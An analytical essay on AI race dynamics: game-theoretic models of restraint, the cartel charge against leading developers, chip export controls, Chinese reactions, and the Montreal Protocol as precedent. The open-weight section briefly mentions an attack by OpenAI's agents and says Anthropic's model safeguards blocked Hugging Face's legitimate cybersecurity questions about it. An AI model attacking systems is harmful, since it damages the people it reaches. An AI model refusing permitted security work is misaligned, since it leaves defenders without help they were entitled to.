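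Money is part of the reason an agreement might not hold. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for very large share offerings when their leaders called for a slower pace, though OpenAI put its own off for the year. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A limit that investors took seriously could therefore cost many people who have nothing to do with AI development, and they would complain to politicians.

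National rivalry adds to the pressure. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that a moratorium by one country would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after campaigners called for a ban in October 2025. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes this argument in order to answer it. The argument is a good one against one country stopping alone, but it has little bearing on an agreement that also binds China.

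*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive number that measures how intense the rivalry is. In this model, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure. If work on alignment also slows progress, both countries do as little of it as they can.

The conclusion depends heavily on that definition, which leaves out any loss from an accident. It also allows for an agreement. If ψ is 1, two equally capable countries that slow down by the same amount lose no security, because the two changes cancel out, but they need a way to stop each other from cheating.

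### The argument as a repeated game

Rivals that deal with each other for years can punish cheating, and a repeated game shows when the threat of punishment is enough. Suppose two companies agree to hold back, and in every period each decides whether to keep the agreement. Four payoffs are possible in a period:

- T, for *temptation*, goes to a company that cheats unnoticed while the other holds back.
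- R, for *reward*, goes to each company when both hold back.
- P, for *punishment*, goes to each when both race.
- S, for *sucker*, goes to a company that holds back while the other cheats.

In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S, where T is a company's payoff from racing while its rival holds back, R is its payoff if both hold back, P if both race, and S if it alone holds back. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a company puts on the next period compared with this one, so that a patient company has a δ close to 1. Suppose a company discovers its rival's cheating after k periods, and both then race for good.

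1. A company that always keeps the agreement earns R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ).
2. A cheater earns T for k periods and P from then on. That adds up to [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ).
3. Cheating doesn't pay if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) leaves R ≥ T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k.
4. The right-hand side equals T − δ^k(T − P), so the condition becomes δ^k(T − P) ≥ T − R.
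5. Dividing by T − P gives δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The left-hand side shrinks as detection takes longer. The right-hand side grows as cheating becomes more profitable.

If R = 3, P = 1, δ = 0.9 and T = 4, the right-hand side is 1/3. Since 0.9^10 is about 0.35 and 0.9^11 about 0.31, restraint survives a detection delay of up to 10 periods. If the cheater can also use its secret model to speed up its own research, and this raises T to 6, the right-hand side becomes 0.6 and restraint survives a delay of only 4 periods. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these payoffs for a real company.

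| T | δ | (T − R)/(T − P) | Longest delay restraint survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 10 periods |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 4 periods |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 4 periods |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 2 periods |

The lower rows show the effect of impatience. A company that expects the race to end soon puts little weight on later periods, so the threat of future racing hardly deters it from breaking an agreement. Companies that expect to automate their own research within a year or two may be in this position.

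Agreements are harder to sustain when the companies and states that build AI also use it. Internal use raises the payoff from cheating, T, because a better model helps to make the next one. It probably also lengthens the detection delay, k, since a company can't sell a forbidden model for long without someone noticing, but might use one in its own offices for months. Outside inspectors and other ways to shorten the delay therefore matter a great deal. With T at 6 and the discount factor δ at 0.9, an agreement fails when detection takes 5 periods but holds when it takes 4. If detection took a single period, cheating would be worthwhile only if T were above 21.

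The sucker's payoff (S) affects whether the companies start to show restraint, although it doesn't appear in the condition. Each would race if it expected the other to race, because the payoff from mutual racing (P) is larger than S. Mutual racing is therefore stable however patient the companies are, and the condition shows only that restraint is possible. The threat to race for ever after someone cheats must also be believable. Both companies would earn more by going back to restraint, so a cheater may hope for forgiveness.

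OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 don't test the condition, because neither company had promised a rival that it would pause.

### When cheating endangers the cheater

So far the example has counted only the gains from a secret model. Suppose cheating also brings the cheater an expected loss of 4 from an accident, such as a 4% chance of losing 100. T then falls from 6 to 2, less than the 3 a company earns by holding back. Neither company wants to cheat on a partner that complies, even if nobody would find out. The problem is now one of trust, as in the assurance game that the chief executives describe.

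Trust can still fail. Suppose that S is 0 before any accident and that an accident hurts both companies equally. A company that holds back while its rival races then gets −4. If both race and two racers are no more dangerous than one, each gets 1 − 4 = −3, so a company that expects its rival to race should race too. But if two racers are twice as dangerous, each gets 1 − 8 = −7. Holding back is then better whatever the rival does, and the companies hardly need an agreement.

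Trump and Amodei disagree most about the expected loss. If the warnings are a hoax, the loss is close to zero and T stays at 6. If an AI attack could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, as Amodei fears, T might be far below R. They could therefore agree completely about the value of beating China and still draw opposite conclusions. The Straits Times expected American policymakers to act only after an event forced them to, which makes sense if it would take an event to change their estimate of the loss.

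However, a company counts only the losses it would bear itself, and most of the damage from a large cyberattack would fall on other people. Cheating could therefore be terrible for the world and still profitable for the cheater, unless the law made the cheater pay for the damage. Sacks mentioned liability to cast doubt on the companies' motives, but it would help an agreement here because it lowers T, the payoff from cheating.

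### When a lead can't be undone

The repeated game also assumes that the victim can punish the cheater, which is no longer true if a secret lead compounds until it is decisive. The cheater then keeps getting T or more forever and never falls back to P. Since T is larger than R, cheating is the better choice however patient the company is, and the formula no longer applies. To prevent this, an agreement would have to expose cheating early enough for the others to respond before the lead became decisive.

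This is the best argument for Trump's view, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) develops it formally. In its model, two players race for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner, while a catastrophe would hurt both. Racing for the decisive advantage is the only rational strategy, even though the players know it could ruin them. Verification slows the race while the technology is in development but adds instability in the final "breakout" stage. With AI, for example, an inspector's report that one company is almost finished could give its rival a reason to hurry.

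So far, leads in AI haven't been decisive. Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and The Straits Times noted in September that new Chinese models had narrowed the gap with the best American ones. If leads compounded quickly, the leader should have pulled away by now. But past leads came from research done mostly by people, and they may be a poor guide to what happens once AI does most of it.

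Amodei argues that a speed limit, slowing AI development from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", would give up "relatively little strategic advantage", ABC News reports. He compares it with the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country its deterrent. The comparison is weakest on his opponents' strongest point, which is that a hidden AI system, unlike a hidden missile, could help design a better one.

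### Two earlier models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with no agreement, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

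A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The claim "Whoever wins AI, wins" suggests a value near 1.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety when μ is at least en. With two teams (n = 2), μ = 1 and an enmity of e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. With two teams but an enmity of one half, it is zero.

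Knowledge of capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In the two-team case with full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% whether teams learn only their own capabilities or everyone's. A team that discovers it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

That result counts less against outside inspection than it seems to, because it assumes a single race in which teams choose their safety levels once and can't respond to a rival's cheating. In a repeated game, teams can use information about their rivals to punish cheating. Confirming that a company is keeping to a limit is also different from revealing how close it is to winning.

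*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a race over time between two states. They gain knowledge by chance and decide in each period whether to use a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster costs both states 1. Since e is less than 1, both would rather lose than have a disaster. The technology is safe at the highest level of knowledge.

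In this model, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. If the two sides are bitter enemies and the trailing side is fairly capable, the trailing side gambles on technology it doesn't understand, because waiting probably means losing. It becomes more careful if it catches up. It waits if it is too far behind to win even by gambling, or if the hostility is moderate. An American policy of staying ahead, including the chip controls, could therefore reduce the risk if it kept China very far behind, but increase the risk if China were still close enough to gamble.

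Safety research can also increase the danger. In one example with low enmity, both sides always use their most powerful technology when the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Just above that level, the laggard can hold back. Lowering the risk from 18% to 16% therefore makes each attempt safer but can make a disaster more likely overall. Reducing enmity never increases the danger in the model. This is the firmest result that Armstrong and colleagues and *Safety Not Guaranteed* have in common.

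### What newer models change

Roussel and colleagues changed two of Armstrong's assumptions. In their model, states can only race or pause, and losing control of a superintelligence can be far worse than losing to a rival. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of experts.

Both states race if they think a catastrophe would do little harm, and both pause if they think the harm would be very great. Between these extremes, they may face a trust game, in which each will pause if it expects the other to, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. A pause is possible under a wider range of conditions if winning brings a smaller advantage, or if states are less sure that superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues concede that this range currently looks limited. Two of them belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns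 for a ban, but that affiliation does not affect what follows from the payoffs they chose.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern in a model where companies can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, and a racing company advances at speed 1. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

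If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the risk, measured as an equivalent constant rate, is below that figure, only racing is stable. A company that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − g)α. When the risk is between the two figures, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable. Above the higher figure, racing is no longer stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two figures are 0.5 and 1.

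Even a small loss from slowing down alone can be enough to keep a race going. In one modelled case with a risk of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival races earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it keeps racing. Slowing down would reduce its earnings by about 1.5%, so it races, even though both would be better off if both slowed down.

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each company's progress stays hidden until it releases a model. Pacing fails however short the delay if the risk is low, and can survive any delay if the risk is high. At intermediate risk, pacing can hold only up to a certain delay, beyond which a company gains too large a lead before its rival notices. If the risk is constant, their condition has the same form as δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). They conclude that companies can gain by revealing their internal progress early, for instance to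 embedded evaluators. This reverses the practical lesson of Armstrong's model, because companies that can respond to each other can use the information.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* models companies that can't restart once they stop, and that each suspect the other may be a type that never stops. Both race until disaster strikes if trust is low enough, but two rational companies are very unlikely to race for ever if it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can make outcomes worse before it makes them better. A company that will quickly learn whether its rival has stopped has a reason to wait and stop second, and its rival can reason in the same way.

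The effect of competition on the speed of AI development is harder to estimate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during a takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the takeoff lasts 18 months if the companies race. A shared limit on how much computing power each may use for research would extend it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

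The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the competition to fit an assumed racing speed, so these figures aren't forecasts. The model is more useful for comparing policies. In it, if only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down partway, and the world gets only part of the benefit. The White House accord of September doesn't slow the race in the model, because it contains no limit on speed.

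If each of these companies published every research finding immediately, none could get ahead, and all would choose to slow to the coordinated pace even without a limit. Gan notes that real companies publish late, keep some research private and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they do publish.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a more limited exchange, in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leading country shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without outside enforcement because each side would lose something by ending it. When the rewards for being first are high, it works only if the gap between the two countries is within a certain range. The leading country must also be willing to share, and Trump has said that leaders don't open up to their rivals.

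## The view that proposed limits mainly restrain rivals

Companies and states can most easily keep the limits they propose when they already meet them. A company that already tests its models in a certain way has no reason to cheat on a rule requiring such tests, while its competitors may have to hire staff, share secrets or delay a launch to comply. Critics of the leading developers and of the American government think most of the limits proposed in 2026 work like this. They think such limits might well hold, but mainly because the burden falls on the proposers' rivals.

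A limit can favour its proposer even if it also sets the proposer back. The formula from *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, own capability minus ψ times the rival's, applies to companies too, with ψ as the weight placed on the rival's capability. If a rule sets the proposer back by *a* and its rival by *b*, the proposer's position changes by ψ*b* − *a*, so it gains whenever ψ is greater than *a*/*b*. For example, if the rule delays the proposer by one month and the rival by five, the proposer gains at any ψ above 0.2. A company that shows a limit would set it back therefore hasn't yet answered the charge that the limit mainly restrains rivals.

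### The cartel charge

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the accusation most fully. Competing at the frontier is expensive, and OpenAI's losses kept growing in the second quarter of 2026 despite record revenue. If the leading developers all slow down together, each can spend less on training without fear that a more aggressive competitor will overtake it. Regulation would then keep newcomers out, because only rich companies could afford to comply.

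The magazine offers two precedents. During the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed that trade associations keep prices high with the government's help. His plan covered only firms with at least 50 employees. Earlier, American railway companies had lobbied for laws that made them publish their rates, which stopped members of the cartel from secretly undercutting one another. The magazine thinks embedded evaluators would likewise stop AI developers from secretly undercutting one another.

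Despite the railway comparison, the presence of evaluators can't show whether this agreement is meant to keep prices high or to improve safety, because any agreement between competitors needs a way to catch cheats. What the members restrict is more informative. A classic cartel restricts sales to raise the price, whereas Amodei's proposed waiting period restricts only research. Slower research could still save the companies a great deal of money, so that part of the charge stands.

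In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes. But he objects that Amodei has consistently asked for the kind of regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, in which the government requires everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also observes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. He would prefer that regulators enforce the law aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. Developers can't satisfy a liability rule in advance by having the right procedures, so the rule gives less of an advantage to those that adopted them first.

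Three days after Amodei's essay, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, accused companies of seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He named no company and said this was his personal opinion. He was alarmed that companies wanted new regulations and an exemption from competition law at the same time. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies", though Cohere competes with them.

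A month earlier, Ferguson had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Low entry costs make a cartel hard to sustain, but they also give leading companies a stronger motive to ask for barriers.

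### What the companies can answer

Amodei's proposals largely exempt small firms. In June, he asked in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for mandatory testing only of models above a threshold of computing power, which is in effect a spending threshold. His November principles apply only at or near the frontier. New York's RAISE Act, which Anthropic supported, requires safety frameworks from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

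The exemptions answer the claim that regulation would stop new companies from getting started, but they are a weaker answer to the cartel charge. Swope's plan also exempted small firms, and a challenger worries the leaders most when it has almost caught up, which is also when the rules start to apply to it. A developer that gives away a very capable model may be exempt under a threshold based on revenue but not under one based on computing power.

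Another reply, from Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, is that a chief executive can care about safety even if the company needs to please investors. He adds that Amodei was calling for regulation long before he had the power to bring it about. The American Conservative itself traces his calls to 2023, when he asked a Senate committee for a "testing and auditing regime". Anthropic was then far smaller than OpenAI and had much less of a position to protect.

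The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in the autumn are better evidence than anyone's character. No rival is known to have slowed down with them, so *b* was zero and each company lost *a*. Burden shifting can't explain the delays, although both companies also had security problems to fix.

The White House accord of September 29 fits Karpf's description more closely. It calls for internal monitoring, an internal verification team, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to AI Central, a newsletter hostile to the companies' safety campaign, the frontier developers that signed already had such arrangements and would benefit later if Congress turned the accord into law, because they would already comply while smaller developers would have to build everything from scratch. That advantage depends on Congress leaving out the kind of exemptions Amodei has proposed.

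### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026 an open-weight model from China, Kimi K3, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so customers paying for closed models had a cheap alternative. The New York Times reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had spent weeks debating with the Treasury and commerce secretaries whether to intervene. The Decoder's summary of the report, *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, lists sanctions and trade bans among the measures the administration considered.

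On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Both companies had a commercial interest in what those policymakers decided, and David Sacks and other critics saw a danger of regulatory capture.

Both companies denied wanting the government to ban the products they had warned about. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework for evaluating new models, but did not explain how the framework would work. Within days OpenAI signed a letter led by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google held back at first but later signed too.

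Anthropic did not sign. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei says his company has "never advocated" a ban. He acknowledges that one would protect American developers from competition but says this was never his goal. He also thinks a ban would do little for security, since the people most likely to misuse a model aren't legitimate American businesses. He instead wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

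The first two fall mainly on Chinese developers. The third would also bind Anthropic, but the test would be a heavier burden on its rivals. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous after release, its developer can change the safeguards or cut off access. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither, so it would have to meet a higher standard before release. This lack of control after release is also the main safety reason for the test, so the unequal burden is weak evidence of Amodei's motive.

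Restricting open models also makes some security work harder. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked its cybersecurity questions, according to The American Conservative. Hugging Face instead used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, to decode what the agents had done.

The opponents of a ban had their own interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft rents computing power to them. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether the companies' support was genuine. The administration backed off, at least for the moment. OpenAI both warned about open-weight models and signed the letter defending them, so its conduct doesn't fit a simple story of two companies lobbying for a ban.

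### Controls on what others can buy

Export controls are the clearest example of a limit on others, because they restrict what foreign buyers can obtain while domestic companies keep using the same goods. WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the purpose of American chip controls as slowing Chinese AI and giving the United States more time to advance its own.

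Amodei has long argued for such controls. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren met with him in February 2026 and then announced a bipartisan bill to ban the sale of certain AI chips to China. In September he asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Several bills in Congress have similar aims. Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026) covers some of them, and Rocco's *Senate NDAA takes major step to strengthen AI chip export controls* describes three that senators planned to add to the annual defence bill.

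| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend controls to chips that foreign customers use through cloud services |
| SAFE Chips Act | Require licences for advanced data-centre chips and deny them to adversaries |
| GAIN AI Act | Tie export licences to priority for American buyers |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Keep advanced AI chips from foreign competitors |
| Chip Security Act | Require mechanisms that detect smuggling |
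| MATCH Act | Stop China from getting advanced chipmaking equipment through foreign suppliers |

None of these provisions limits what American developers may train or how they may use the resulting models. The GAIN AI Act could even increase the supply of chips to American developers.

The costs fall on other companies. Chipmakers lose sales, and O'Bagy, of the industry association TechNet, warns that the tracking required by the Chip Security Act would raise costs for American firms and their customers. CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, points out that the United States also asks companies in allied countries to give up significant Chinese revenue while American chip firms can still sell some advanced AI chips to China. A developer such as Anthropic buys chips rather than selling them, so it can support the controls at almost no cost to itself.

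Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, its main Chinese competitor. He thought the gap could reach 17 times by 2027 and attributed much of it to export controls. Yet by some measures Chinese models were as capable as American ones in September. The controls appear to have held back China's chips much more than its models.

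In October China proposed its own controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Unlike the American bills, which would withhold hardware that a rival needs to build AI, the Chinese draft would withhold technology that China has already developed.

The draft also restricts less. Foreign users could still reach a restricted Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface, though a company would need permission to deploy the model overseas. Technology that is already public would be exempt. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect. Like American officials, the commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse,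 but the draft controls exports and gives Chinese developers no reason to train or use less AI at home.

### Chinese responses to the call for pacing

Chinese officials and state media quickly noticed the chip provisions in Amodei's essay. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said on September 14 that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and serve nobody. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, a top security official, had published an essay the day before accusing "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. Chen also saw dangers in AI itself, warning that in hostile hands it could threaten China's political security and critical infrastructure.

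Global Times, a state-run newspaper, was harsher. Its editorial, quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, accused Amodei of trying to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of AI governance. The Chinese text, carried by Beijing Daily, describes the plan as at first resembling a campaign against "involution", a common Chinese word for exhausting competition that benefits nobody. As Taiwan's United Daily News summarised it, the editorial mainly objected that the United States would first choke off China's supplies to widen the gap, and only then negotiate a joint slowdown, with conditions.

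Amodei's words support that reading. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes his belief that the measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei contradicted himself by wanting both China's cooperation and its relative decline. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University saw a commercial motive in the threat that cheap Chinese open models pose to Anthropic's business.

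One answer to the charge of contradiction is that the chip controls might make American restraint possible. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China refused to slow down. A larger lead would let American developers slow down without being overtaken, and no American government is likely to accept a slowdown on other terms. But the controls would also deliberately weaken China's negotiating position, which makes the plan unattractive to Beijing.

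Chinese state media have their own interest in ending the chip controls. In July, Hu Dingkun (2026) argued in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* that American safety limits were a way to reserve the best AI for American use, citing the export controls on two Anthropic models and the restricted release of GPT-5.6. He claimed that China had never restricted any country's use of its models, but the October draft made that contrast with the United States harder to draw.

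Distrust of the American companies extends beyond officials. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu expected AI to match his skill in his speciality within a year, and he mourned the loss. He kept working because other companies would build the same models anyway, writing, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race". American executives give almost the same reason for wanting a shared limit. But Liu especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and he thought everyone should have open and cheap access to it. An engineer who sees the race as destructive might still reject a limit if Anthropic designed it.

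### Four questions for any proposal

To see where the burden of a proposed limit falls, it helps to ask whether the proposer already complies, who doesn't, whether the limit covers the proposer's internal use, and what the proposer would give up. The table applies these questions to the first step of Amodei's September plan and to the chip controls he wants alongside it.

| Question | Embedded evaluators at every frontier developer | American chip controls on China |
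|---|---|---|
| Does the proposer already comply? | Anthropic promised to on the day it made the proposal | American developers have nothing to comply with |
| Who doesn't? | OpenAI until it made the same promise, SpaceX, and developers in China | Chinese developers that want the chips |
| Does it reach the proposer's internal use? | Evaluators can inspect it but can't restrict it | No |
| What would the proposer give up? | Some secrecy, but no speed | Chip sales, which AI developers don't make |

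On every question, the chip controls seem to shift the burden onto rivals. The evaluators are a mixed case. Anthropic had already committed itself and would lose little time, but it would expose its training methods and mistakes to outsiders. Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He meant this as reassurance, but a critic can read it as an admission that the leaders would keep their places, since even an equal slowdown tends to preserve the existing order.

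His November proposal for a waiting period is less open to this criticism. It covers internal use, and the wait he wants in law is much longer than Anthropic's own, so the company would lose research time. Karpf wrote his criticism in September, and it fits that month's plan much better than the later one.

These questions are about who bears the burden of a limit, and a limit that favors whoever proposed it can still make everyone safer. If evaluators find a serious flaw at a competitor, the public benefits regardless of what Anthropic hoped to gain. But self-interest matters for an agreement because rivals have to accept the terms, and they have little reason to do so if they would bear most of the burden.

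### Evidence that would separate the two motives

A company in the lead will support a limit that favours it, whether it is sincere or trying to burden its rivals. Its behaviour should show which once the limit starts to work against it. If Anthropic fell behind, or reached one of its proposed capability thresholds before its safeguards were ready, it would keep supporting the rule and hold its model back if it were sincere, but would look for exceptions if it wanted an advantage.

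A company's choice between a strict and a lenient version of the same rule also helps test this view. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and public reports on the results, and that let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. Axios reported in July that OpenAI had endorsed a later version without those provisions. Anthropic chose to expose itself to more scrutiny and possible penalties, but this is only modest evidence in its favour, because it may have expected to pass the tests more easily than its competitors.

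Spending figures would help test the charge that the leading developers are acting as a cartel. If they slowed down to save money, their total spending on training and research should fall and their profits should rise. If they slowed down for safety, much of the money should move to safety and security work. Anthropic's transfer of staff in the autumn is some evidence that safety was the reason, but a few months of one company's staffing decisions aren't enough to settle the question.

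The most informative evidence about the chip controls would be what Washington would accept in return for lifting them. A government that saw the controls as protection during a slowdown should be ready to relax them once China accepted limits and inspections that Washington could trust, while one that wanted the lead for its own sake would refuse. Amodei's hope of widening the lead for three to five years fits the second attitude better. China could face a similar test, since an offer to accept inspections in return for chips would show that it objected to the terms and not to being limited at all.

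## How ozone chemicals and battleships were limited by states that made and used them

Governments have agreed before to limit things they both made and relied on, even though each began by proposing the limit that would burden it least. In 1922 five naval powers limited their battleships. In 1987 a larger group of countries agreed to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The naval treaty lasted until the end of 1936, while the ozone agreement is still in force and has become much stricter.

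### Two proposals that suited their authors

CFCs were cheap, stable and non-toxic, and companies used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, plastic foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them down and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules, and the ozone layer blocks ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer.

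The United States banned non-essential CFC spray cans in 1978. American consumption fell by half, and DuPont, the largest producer, lost a third of its CFC business (Smith, 1998). In 1983 the United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland proposed a similar worldwide ban. They argued that they had already shown that the alternatives worked and were affordable, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), an essay that draws on American negotiator Richard Benedick's book of the same name. For the same reason, the ban would have cost them very little.

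The European Community (EC) wanted to cap CFC production capacity and cut the use of CFCs in spray cans by 30%. It already had such a cap at home and reported no particular problem with it. The Commission of the European Communities' *Third Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1985), a paper for the negotiators, explains why the cap was so easy to meet. European plants were running at about 65% of capacity, so output could grow by more than half before reaching the limit, which the Commission thought might happen around 2000.

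Each side was right about the weakness of the other's plan. Between 1976 and 1983, the main producers' sales of the two most common CFCs for use in spray cans fell from 432,000 to 212,000 tonnes, while sales for all other uses rose from 318,000 to 433,000 tonnes. In the UN Environment Programme's *Facing a Distant Threat*, the programme's head found this rise disturbing. The Commission calculated that if these other uses grew by 3% a year, total production would roughly triple before 2030 whatever happened to spray cans.

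By January 1985 the American-led group was offering four alternative sets of limits. The Commission found that one option limited a country's use of CFCs but let it produce any amount for export, while another capped its production capacity but let it import freely. UNEP (1985) records that the UN programme's governing council had recommended both lower use and no new capacity in 1980. Each group was now pressing for the half of that recommendation it had already carried out, and the Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits.

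### How the Montreal Protocol broke the deadlock

Later in 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica in early spring had fallen about 40% below its level in the 1960s. Most scientists regarded this "ozone hole" as an anomaly, because their models predicted no global loss for at least 20 years at current emissions. But it frightened the public, and formal negotiations began in December 1986.

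Benedick (2005) told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that company executives often sat on European delegations. His team once came across an official EC instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. Benedick was the chief American negotiator, so he is hardly neutral, but the Commission's own figures support his view that the European position suited European producers.

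The agreement signed in Montreal on 16 September 1987 limits both production and consumption. The treaty text, which the Official Journal of the European Communities printed as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988), defines the second quantity in terms of the first:

consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that produces 300 units, imports 20 and exports 100 consumes 300 + 20 − 100 = 220. Nobody had to count the CFCs in each refrigerator or spray can. That made the limit much easier to check, because thousands of companies used CFCs but, by the Commission's estimate, only about 20 had some 90% of the world's production capacity.

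Each limit closes a gap that the other would leave open. If the treaty had limited only consumption, the same country could have raised production to 1,000 units by exporting 800 of them. It could have imported as much as it liked if the treaty had limited only production. The Commission had complained about both gaps two years earlier.

The units are tonnes weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as 1 and a tonne of CFC-115 as 0.6, so each country could decide which CFCs to cut first. The table shows what the treaty required if the country in the example produced its 300 units and consumed its 220 in 1986, the base year.

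| From | Consumption limit | Production limit | Production limit with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1989 (1986 level) | 220 | 300 | 330 |
| July 1993 (80%) | 176 | 240 | 270 |
| July 1998 (50%) | 110 | 150 | 195 |

Producers could use the allowance only to supply developing countries or to take over production from plants in other member countries. Halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, were subject only to a freeze, starting in 1992.

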